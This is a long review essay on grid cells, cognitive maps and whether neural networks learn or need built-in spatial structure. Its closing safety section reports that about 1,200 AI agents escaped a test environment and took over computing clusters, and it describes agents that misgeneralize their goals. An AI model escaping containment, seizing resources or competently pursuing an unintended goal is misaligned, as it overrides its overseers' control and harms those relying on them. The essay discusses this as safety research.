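Some designers have also borrowed the hexagonal pattern. *GridPE* (2024) describes a position code based on grid cells that works in any number of dimensions, and reports consistent gains and strong extrapolation. Like rotary encoding, it represents position with a set of waves. A gain over other codes could therefore come from a better choice of directions and wavelengths, and would then be weak evidence about grid cells.

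Chu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*, looked more closely at what the hexagonal pattern contributes. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches. The usual rotary code uses half its channels for horizontal position and half for vertical, so the contribution of position to the match between two patches is a sum:

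*F*(Δ*x*) + *G*(Δ*y*)

If one patch is eight steps to the right of another, the vertical part of the code still matches perfectly. A patch the same distance away along a diagonal matches perfectly in neither part, so the code represents equal distances differently depending on direction.

The researchers replaced the horizontal and vertical directions with three directions 120 degrees apart, as in a grid cell's pattern. They measured how much the match varied around a circle of patches at the same distance. With the three directions alone, it varied about as much as with the standard code. The variation fell more than eightfold only when they also rotated the directions by a different angle in each attention head. Using two directions per head instead of three increased the variation again, so both features mattered. Rotating the directions differently in each head has no obvious counterpart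 in a grid module, whose cells share an orientation.

Chu and colleagues report that their two grid-inspired codes improved recognition on five sets of images, including everyday objects, satellite pictures and retinal scans. These tests measure performance on new images of a familiar kind, not out-of-distribution generalisation. The results suggest that a position code should treat all directions alike, and the hexagonal pattern is part of one way to do this.

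### Analogies outside the training range

In *Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Cell Code*, Mondal, Frankland and colleagues (2023) tested a grid code on problems other than navigation. In their analogy task, the network was given points *A*, *B* and *C* on a plane and had to choose, from seven options, the point *D* that made the step from *C* to *D* equal the step from *A* to *B*. All the training problems came from one square region. The test problems were analogies of the same kind, either shifted diagonally by up to nine times the width of that square or enlarged up to nine times. In a second task, the network had to add and multiply points, and the test answers again lay outside the training region.

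The network received each point as the activity of 900 artificial grid cells, with 100 phases at each of nine spacings. It also learned which cells to attend to. The training rule for this maximised the determinant of a matrix of the cells' variances and correlations, which favoured cells whose activity varied a lot across the training problems and did not duplicate that of other cells. For two cells with a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r*, the determinant is 1 − *r*², which is 1 if the cells are uncorrelated and 0 if they are copies of each other.

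Mondal and colleagues report strong generalisation on both tasks. A repeating code should help with shifted analogies. If the activity of a group of cells repeats every 20 steps, moving all four points by 100 steps leaves it unchanged, so the group responds to the shifted problem outside the training region as it did to the original inside.

Temporal context normalisation, an earlier method that the paper mentions, also produced out-of-distribution generalisation, without the repeating pattern of grid cells. It rescales the items in each problem relative to one another. Both methods keep the relations between items and discard much of the information about where the problem lies. Mondal and colleagues assumed that the grid code already covered the whole test area, so the network had to extend a rule to new places but did not have to extend its map.

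### A world model on a torus

*Vector Quantization in the Brain* (Peng, Dong and Wu, 2025) built grid-like codes into a world model that predicts what an agent will see after a series of actions. The model represents a scene by the positions of several bumps of activity, each on its own torus. Each action moves the bumps by fixed amounts. Given some images and the actions between them, the model tries every starting position for each bump, works out the path the actions would produce, and keeps the path that best matches the encoded images. To predict further ahead, it applies the next actions to the bumps and turns the result back into images.

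The researchers tested the model on mazes, street photographs and pictures of objects whose features change. They compared it with models of similar size that first compress each image and then learn how the compressed images change over time. The new model did better on long predictions, while one of the other models' images became blurry.

This advantage may have little to do with the torus. The researchers specified by hand how each action moves the bumps, whereas TEM and the rival models had to learn what their actions did. A model that starts with the correct rule for turning left has one less source of error at every step. A fairer control would use the same hand-written rules with bumps on a flat sheet. If that model predicted equally well over distances that fit on the sheet, the gain would come from the rules rather than the torus.

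### How wide should a place field be?

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *The Hippocampal Place Field Gradient*, use a mathematical model and simulations to show that place fields can affect generalisation too. Their simulated agent moves on a circular track divided into regions. In some regions it must apply the logical rule AND to two inputs, and in others OR. It learns from examples at a limited number of positions and then has to choose correctly all round the track.

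With few examples, wide place fields worked better, because what the agent learned at one position also affected its choices nearby. With many examples, narrow fields worked better, because they marked the boundaries between regions more precisely. The theory finds the best width σ for regions of width *D* by maximising

σ × exp(−(πσ/*D*)²)

The first factor increases with field width because wider fields spread what the agent has learned further, and the second decreases because they also blur neighbouring regions together. The best width is *D*/(π√2), or about 0.23 *D*. The derivation approximates the layout of regions by a single wave, but in simulations with the full layout, the best width also grew in proportion to *D*.

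In this model, grid-like waves of different lengths add up to make the place fields, and the shortest wave limits how narrow a field can be. But the benefit comes from matching the width of the fields to the task, however the fields arise. The test positions also lie on the same track as the training positions, so the agent is filling gaps between its examples, not extending a rule to a new range. The best width also depends on the size of the regions on the track. The formula gives about 5.6 units for regions 25 units wide but 1.1 for regions 5 units wide, which fields of 5.6 units would blur together.

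## Do artificial learners pick up maps they were not trained to use?

Most neural networks have no built-in grid or counter, but they might still acquire a map while learning something else, as Tolman's rats seemed to. A network trained to reach certain goals could learn where everything else is, and one trained to predict a taxi's next turn could learn the street plan.

### Objects that were never goals

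In *Latent learning*, posted as a preprint in 2025 and published in June 2026, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues tested Tolman's question on artificial agents. The agents moved through mazes of rooms joined by doors and could see only the 5-by-5 patch of squares around them. Each maze contained 20 objects. During training, 15 served as goals, while the agents passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. The researchers then told the agents to find those five.

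The agents did much worse on the five new goals than on the 15 practised ones, even though they had to reach the practised goals from new starting points. This was true both of agents that learned from reward and of agents that learned by copying the best routes. The reward-trained agents also had to reconstruct everything they saw, so they are unlikely to have ignored the five objects. They sometimes found one by wandering, so even their low scores overstate what they had learned about where the objects were.

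Two simpler tasks show the problem more clearly. Suppose a language model has been trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". It can answer "Who did Plato teach?" from memory, and it can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence is in its prompt. But it will usually fail to answer the second question from memory, even though it has stored the fact and can reverse a fact given in its prompt.

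Lampinen and colleagues tested this with 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. They trained a transformer on all the facts and on the reversed versions of all but 200. The transformer learned the facts and could reverse a relation stated in its prompt, but it scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training.

The other task used 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. The training documents contained the codebooks' definitions and messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definitions but never in the messages. The transformer could recite a definition from memory and could encode those symbols when given the definition. Without the definition, it again scored close to zero on messages made up of those symbols.

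Training changes a network's connections to suit its current task. An agent that runs to a blue pyramid learns which moves lead there, but not how to reach a red sphere it passes on the way. Stimulus-response theorists expected something similar of rats.

The transformer did fairly well even on reversals in a set of more natural texts, where associations often gave strong clues to the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles are birds and that birds have wings can guess that eagles have wings without having been trained on that fact. The transformer's scores dropped when the researchers weakened these clues.

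### Bringing past episodes back

Lampinen and colleagues tried to close the gap with a form of episodic memory, which stores particular experiences. They gave the network three to seven of its past episodes, at least one of which contained the information it needed. The network then did very well on the missing reversals and the unused code symbols. The agents in the mazes also found the five objects significantly more often, though still much less often than the practised goals. Irrelevant episodes hardly helped, so the benefit came from what the episodes contained.

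The networks also had to learn how to use retrieved episodes. Some ordinary training documents contained a fact together with its reversal, or a definition followed by a message that used it. When trained without these documents, the network with retrieved episodes scored only about 12 per cent on the missing reversals and 6 per cent on the unused symbols.

The main limitation is that an "oracle" chose the episodes, using advance information about which ones were relevant. The experiments therefore show what a network can do with the right memory, but not how a real learner could find that memory among thousands, often without knowing what it was looking for. The comparison with the hippocampus is also loose, because damage to that region abolishes latent learning in some experiments but not others.

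*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports a more positive result. Language models improved at mathematics and at operating computer interfaces during a training phase without rewards. After rewards were introduced, they gained more overall than models rewarded throughout. This resembles the late-fed rats' rapid improvement, but the study measured general skill, not whether a model can use something specific it encountered earlier for a new purpose.

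### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that good next-step predictions can be misleading evidence that a network has a map. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

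Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers from scratch on sequences that gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly altered versions of them and a third from random walks. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

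A test called compression checks whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any directions that are legal after one must be legal after the other. A model's score falls if it gives a continuation a reasonable probability after one route but not the other. A model with a true map would score 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50 and the shortest-route model 0.10. A companion test checks whether a model separates routes that end in different places. The random-walk model did almost perfectly, but the other two did badly.

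The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. To test whether the model could have had an accurate map and only made slips in writing out its directions, they added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate and drew that map too. It was much closer to the real Manhattan.

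Detours exposed the same weakness, much as a barrier does in a rat's maze. When the researchers replaced one move in ten with the legal move the model rated least likely, only 6 per cent of the shortest-route model's rides stayed legal throughout. The random-walk model coped with this many detours, but only 51 per cent of its rides stayed legal when they replaced three moves in four.

Large language models had similar problems with seating puzzles. GPT-4, tested in 2024, solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set but not the other.

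### What a network finds easy to learn next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested inductive bias directly. A network that organises its experience around places should learn new facts about those places more readily than facts that do not depend on place.

One of their experiments used networks trained on an agent's moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, briefly retrained a network on a few labelled sequences, and checked how it labelled others. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network with a map should give the two sequences the same label every time, and should often give different labels to sequences that end at different positions.

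Before the retraining, every network's top prediction for the next move was always legal. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, networks tended to treat different boards alike when they had the same legal moves. The networks had been trained only to predict the next move, which doesn't require a full picture of the board.

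The most striking failure involved a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits, which predicted future positions almost perfectly. The researchers retrained it to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program instead found formulas such as the cosine of the cosine of a mass, a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same program found Newton's law when applied to a learner that received the true masses, distances and velocities.

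The test separates prediction from understanding well, because a network can't pass just by being good at its original task. But a network that fails may either lack the map or have one that it can't learn to use in a short period of retraining. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out which.

### Reading a map out of a network

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from the Llama-2 language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and recorded its internal activity at the end of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a coordinate as a weighted sum:

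latitude = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Here *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the activities of the model's units, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted using places with known latitudes. On places not used for fitting, the probe's predictions had an *R*² between 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For places within New York City, the best model's *R*² was only 0.36. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died.

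Part of such a map could come from the probe. Suppose a model has one feature for "in France" and another for "in Japan", but no information about where the countries lie. The probe is trained on the true latitudes, so it can match each feature to the right latitude and produce a fairly accurate world map. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. In the largest model, their measure of error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance would give 0.5. The probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction but not at the right spot, which they call weak evidence that the model had learned the geography itself.

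Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found much of the same map in static word vectors, a far simpler system in which each word has a fixed list of numbers summarising which words tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name, without processing them through a network, and used the averages to predict the places' coordinates with an *R*² between 0.50 and 0.59. The language models did better mostly because they put places in the right country, and every method ordered places poorly within a country.

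*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such maps. It shows that if a continuous quantity, such as latitude or date, drives which words occur together, a linear probe should be able to read that quantity from the word vectors. Towns in the same region share languages, foods and weather, so texts about them share words. A language model that learned only these associations would still contain a rough map.

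Learning from vision is closer to what an exploring animal does. Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, recorded images as a simulated agent walked through a Minecraft landscape with a cave, a forest and a river with a bridge. They trained a network only to predict the next image. A second network could estimate the agent's position from the first network's activity with little error. Distances between activity patterns also reflected distances on the ground, even though parts of the forest looked alike.

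Prediction alone organised the network's experience by place, as it did in the networks that developed place cells by learning to predict sensations. But a route-finding program chose the agent's paths, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could have used its map to navigate.

The same gap affects every decoding study. A researcher may be able to read a position from a network's activity even though nothing later in the network depends on it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues add that researchers can often use probes to read several different descriptions of the world from one network, but that probing doesn't show which one the network uses.

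A more powerful probe makes the problem worse, because it can compute more of the answer itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded the contents of each square in an 11-by-11 grid from the internal activity of an agent that had to cross it. A linear probe was right for 39 per cent of squares, and a small neural network for 76 per cent. The decoded maps were significantly less accurate after the agent had reasoned about its move.

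### Changing the map to see what happens

Researchers can test whether a network uses a map by altering the map and watching what the network does. Gurnee and Tegmark did this on a small scale by fixing the activity of one date-sensitive unit in a Llama-2 model at different levels, which changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song or book appeared. The unit evidently affects answers about dates, but we can infer little from this result about routes between places.

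Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, took the approach much further with the random-walk taxi model. They identified a pattern of activity for each intersection in Manhattan. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they checked, these patterns revealed the taxi's position at least nine times out of ten. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for one next to the destination. In 200 test scenes, the model made the correct move from the new position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted random positions.

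The model also represented the direction of the destination as a circular pattern of activity. When the researchers fixed this pattern at north, the taxi headed roughly north. Without the pattern, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations, so following the streets and heading toward the destination were separate abilities.

Overlap between the model's internal patterns for different intersections can explain why its directions implied such a strange map. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a fairly small part of the network's activity. If the signal for the true position weakens, a similar pattern can outweigh it, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection. This happened most when a ride had already lasted at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from the destination. Such moments were about 50 times as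 common in the test as in rides like those the model had trained on.

This explanation also changes what the compression score means. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model had the right position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors came later, as the ride continued. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position throughout, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. These improvements were only partial, so a weak signal at that stage of processing is not the only cause of the errors.

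The good map belonged only to the model trained on random walks. In the table, Vafa and colleagues measured compression and detours in 2024, and Beckmann and colleagues measured the last column in 2026:

| Training routes | Compression score | Legal rides with one move in ten replaced | Intersections with position decoded at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
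| Altered shortest routes | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The models trained on efficient routes were excellent at finding such routes but had poor maps, while the model trained on random walks had a much better map. The amount of data may explain part of that difference, because the random-walk model trained on far more rides than the shortest-route model. But it trained on only three times as many rides as the model trained on altered routes, and those two models were the same size, so the variety of the rides probably mattered too. Whether a network picks up a map seems to depend heavily on whether its training takes it to places from many directions.

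Language models can also organise relations they have just read. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested 11 open models on short descriptions of families, age rankings and other relations. Given "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", the larger models could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. They could also do this when the names were random letters.

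The researchers recorded a model's activity as it read two prompts about different families, then replaced the activity for "Beth" in one with the activity for "Eve" from the other. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It represented a person's place in the family separately from their name. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine separates structure from content by design, but these models learned to do so from ordinary training on text.

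A second transplant tested how the models store the structure. In the other prompt, Beth was Alice's mother, which made Carol Alice's sister. The researchers copied only the activity for the second statement, "Beth has daughter Carol", into the original prompt. If the models gave each person a position in one coordinate system as they read, the copied activity should have made them identify Carol as Alice's sister. But they generally still identified her as Alice's granddaughter. They had stored the two links separately and combined them when a question required it.

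There were exceptions, especially in family trees, where some answers shifted towards the transplanted relationship. Overall, the models seem to use something closer to a labelled graph than to grid cells, which update a position with every step. These results are also more convincing evidence, because changing the stored relations changed the answers in predictable ways.

### Maps learned from a single prompt

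The relations in those prompts were explicit. An animal has to infer a layout from its own travels, and language models do much worse at the equivalent task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned an arbitrary word to each square of a grid and gave models the words from a random walk, in order. After enough steps, the internal activity of open models reflected the grid, with similar patterns for neighbouring words.

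The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked them to apply it to a new word. On 4-by-4 grids, the open models were right about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some were right more than 75 per cent of the time. These models could learn the rule from the examples, but they made little use of the map they had worked out from the walk, which Lepori and colleagues call "inert".

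Tests published in February 2026 included two more capable models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason in writing before they answered. They did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no mistakes. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

When an agent chooses its own path, poor exploration can also be mistaken for a poor map, as with the mice born without a hippocampus. In *Theory of Space* (2026), GPT-5.2 often turned on the spot until it detected a doorway and then moved towards it. If it saw the door too early, it could skip the rest of its exploration.

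## How good is the argument from animal brains to machine design?

Machines with grid-like structure have had mixed results, and networks without it sometimes learn maps anyway. Much of the case for copying cognitive maps therefore depends on an argument from animals, which has four premises:

1. Animals generalise well from little experience.
2. They can do so partly because evolution has given their brains useful structure.
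3. Researchers can describe that structure abstractly enough to build it into a machine.
4. A machine with the structure would need less training data, or make fewer mistakes outside the range of its data, than a machine without it.

Someone could accept that rats owe their skill in mazes to evolved structure and still doubt that an engineer would gain by copying it.

### Do animals learn from less?

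In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that animals learn quickly because much of what they can do is innate. Engineers used more than 10 million labelled examples to train one system that answers questions about pictures. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many. Zador doubts that children could make up the difference by learning from the much larger number of things they see without labels. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

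Experiments with newborn chicks allow a more direct comparison. The chicks spent their first week with a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. They then chose between that object and an unfamiliar one. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks preferred their own object in 79 per cent of trials when it appeared from the familiar angle and in 69 per cent when it appeared from new ones, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

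Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10,000 simulated images of what a chick would see in its chamber, and the best of them did about as well as the chicks. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood repeated the comparison with vision transformers, which lack a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about space. After training on 80,000 images, these also matched or beat the chicks, although the smallest network did worse than the others.

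Newborns may not be so short of data either. Lee and colleagues calculate that a chick receives 864,000 images in its first 24 hours of sight, if its visual system takes in one image every tenth of a second.

The scoring favoured the transformers. The researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, then tested it on the twelfth, whereas the chicks had no labels and had seen only one range. The transformers' training rule also gave them a bias of their own by treating images close together in time as similar. Still, the experiments weaken the claim that animals generally need far less data than machines, at least for recognising objects.

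### What evolution supplies

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. Zador estimates that a human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and that specifying the target of each one takes about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in total. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. At two bits each, it can hold 6 × 10⁹ bits, so the list would be more than half a million times too large. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it favours general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

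Zador's examples include the cognitive map. Young rats form place fields the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability seems to be innate, while the map of each place is learned. The tori found in rat pups too young to walk are even better evidence that some structure exists before any experience of navigation. But mice without a hippocampus can learn mazes quickly, so place cells can't fully explain fast spatial learning.

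The argument from innateness also changes how we should compare animals with machines. Zador points out that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime. Evolution drew on the lives of a huge number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. If we include their experience, a colt's first steps are not an example of learning from little data. A large network that has trained on a vast amount of text and then picks up a new task from a few examples may be similar to the colt.

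Innate structure in animals is therefore a reason to give machines good starting points, but people need not design them by hand. No engineer designed the rat's grid cells, and developers could also let a long search through data find the structure.

### What should a designer copy?

Convolutional networks are the best precedent for borrowing from the brain. Their inventors drew partly on the way cells in the visual system respond to small patches of the scene. They kept one abstract principle, that the same filter should work everywhere in an image, and left out most of the biology.

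Mathematicians call this kind of principle equivariance:

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input, *f* is the network and *g* is a change such as a shift or a rotation. Changing the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then changing its output. For example, if a network predicts the forces on the atoms in a molecule, turning the molecule by 90 degrees should turn the predicted forces by the same angle. Path integration in grid cells follows a similar rule for an animal's steps across the floor.

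Researchers can thus describe part of the grid code precisely enough to copy it. It is harder to know which other features are worth copying, because brains and computers work under different constraints. A brain has to represent many positions with a limited number of noisy neurons, grow from a small genome and run on little energy. Dorrell and Whittington found that grid cells are the best code only when neurons are scarce and the animal has to integrate paths. A computer can store a position as two ordinary numbers and update them by addition. In the machine trained by He and Wu, ordinary counters worked as well as cyclic ones within the cyclic counters' range.

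Zador anticipates the objection that planes fly without imitating birds. A plane is faster than a bird and carries more, but it can't dive into water to catch a fish. Similarly, Zador argues, what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's can match it. That may prove true of some physical skills, but it is much less convincing for abstract reasoning, where machines that look little like brains have made rapid progress.

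### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument against building human ideas into AI systems. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake methods based on human knowledge. Chess researchers tried to program an understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. Go followed a similar course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

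Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in knowledge because it helps at first and is satisfying to add, though it later limits what the system can learn. Sutton lists "simple ways to think about space" and symmetries among the things designers should not build in, which seems to cover cognitive maps. But Sutton acknowledges in the same essay that modern vision networks use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Sutton's history is a warning about the long run, but a designer can't tell from it which assumptions will last.

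Some recent systems fit Sutton's account. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) cites AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Its designers left out built-in rotational symmetry because they found the system did not need it and was simpler without it.

Mathematics offers a more dramatic example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Strong reasoning evidently does not require a designer to build in a cognitive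 map, though Claude may have acquired map-like structure in training, as the model trained on random taxi rides did.

### Why no free lunch settles little

Supporters of built-in structure sometimes reply that no learner can be good at everything. Suppose a learner is given the correct labels, 0 or 1, for three of four pictures and must predict the fourth. If every possible set of labels is equally likely, the three known labels give no information about the fourth, and any prediction has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that, for all problems of this kind, all learners do equally well on unseen examples when their results are averaged over every possible labelling.

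The no free lunch theorem gives every possible world equal weight, and nearly all of those worlds are random noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures structure by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the data. At most one in about 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, whereas real data usually compress well. A general preference for simple patterns can therefore help with many different problems.

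Goldblum and colleagues tested this by rearranging tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and giving them to convolutional networks. The networks generalised well, although the data had no spatial structure. They also found that language models favoured simple number sequences even before training.

The theorem therefore doesn't help us choose between a built-in map and a more general learner, since both have biases that suit some worlds better than others. The choice depends on how well each bias fits the learner's environment. A map of flat space would help a robot in an open warehouse but mislead it on a spiral ramp.

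### Built-in symmetry with more data and computation

Nobody has tested grid-like structure at the scale of the largest AI systems, but researchers have tested other built-in symmetries with increasing amounts of data and computation. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two types of transformer to predict how solid objects move and collide. One type had to learn from examples that the laws of motion are the same in every position and orientation, while the other had this symmetry built in.

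The built-in symmetry roughly halved the error at every computing budget the researchers tried, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. By their formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The advantage of the symmetry was even larger with little data. But the ordinary transformer became just as data-efficient when the researchers trained it for thousands of passes on randomly moved and rotated copies of the examples, a technique called data augmentation.

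The advantage might not last at much larger scales. The largest compute budget tested was about a million times smaller than those of the largest language models in 2024. The two fitted curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations if extended, but their slopes are too uncertain for this to be a forecast. Brehmer and colleagues also counted theoretical operations, and a network with built-in symmetry can be slower in practice on existing hardware.

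In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) reached a conclusion that opposes Sutton's more directly. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict energies and the forces between atoms, and found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. Rewarding an ordinary network for behaving symmetrically did not seem to give the same benefit. However, they left out ordinary transformers because these became unstable as they grew, and every network had to fit on a single graphics processor.

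Artificial learners may need only a small amount of built-in structure. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* that ordinary networks can learn rotational symmetry quite accurately from augmented data, but that adding the minimum necessary structure made them more stable and accurate. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that small transformers learn shifts, rotations and changes of scale more efficiently than combinations of these. The standard design may therefore already contain some of the useful bias.

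These experiments are good evidence against a general rule that designers should leave every symmetry to learning. They are weaker evidence for grid cells, because the laws of physics are the same in every orientation, whereas the spaces that animals and robots move through have walls, slopes and dead ends. For most problems in language or mathematics, nobody knows which symmetry a designer should build in.

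### Where built-in structure still has an advantage

Data efficiency is the clearest remaining advantage of building in a symmetry. When examples are expensive to collect and the designer knows the symmetry exactly, building it in can reduce both the data and the computation needed. Augmentation may be just as data-efficient, but the network needs training time to learn the symmetry.

Structure can also help a learner handle longer inputs, as it did for He and Wu's machine. But the network with a memory tape handled longer inputs without grid-like counters.

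The third advantage is that engineers can know some of a machine's behaviour before they test it. If a network is equivariant by design, the equation holds for every rotation, including ones absent from the training data, whereas engineers can check a learned symmetry only on a sample of rotations. The guarantee is narrow, though, because the network can be equally wrong about a molecule in every orientation. Similarly, He and Wu could predict how accuracy would fall once a string was longer than the machine's counter could represent, which is useful to an engineer even though the machine still fails.

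### The safety version of the argument

Predictability is also central to a recent argument about AI safety by Nina Miolane, who directs the Geometric Intelligence Lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Miolane's essay *Universality of geometric computation in brains, machines* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and took control of computing clusters at Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models. Miolane supports stricter containment but regards it as preparation to react. Miolane wants scientific laws that would predict what AI systems will do, much as engineers calculate in advance what loads a bridge can bear, and argues that the brain suggests such laws exist.

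The torus is an encouraging example because researchers can derive it from a few assumptions about movement and then find it in recordings. But it describes only the states available to a group of grid cells. A rat at a junction has the same torus whether it is about to turn left or right. To predict an agent's behaviour, researchers would also need to know what it is trying to reach.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider programme, in the hope that neuroscience can help AI systems cope with unexpected inputs, do what people intend and become easier to inspect. Cognitive maps mainly concern the first aim. The paper describes many of the proposals as "in embryonic form" and recommends copying only selected features of the brain, since humans also wage wars and make biased judgements. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) is enthusiastic about brain-inspired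 AI but warns that systems that keep learning after release will be hard to certify. These would include a robot that continually updates its map.

Better maps would not necessarily give a machine better goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese in many different mazes, where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent could still navigate new mazes, but it went to the corner and ignored the cheese. During training, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had earned the same rewards.

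An agent that uses the successor representation stores its predictions of future visits separately from its record of rewards. If that record wrongly gives a corner a high value, better predictions will only help the agent reach the corner more reliably. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about any agent that plans with separate models of its surroundings and of reward. If such an agent has the wrong goal, it may just get lost with a poor map, but with a good one it can pursue that goal competently in places its designers never tested.

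More varied training can help an agent learn the intended goal. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to run to the end of each level of a video game, where there was always a coin, and then usually ignored coins in other places. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The designers had to know that the coin could be somewhere other than the end of the level, and they could not have learned that from a better map of the level.
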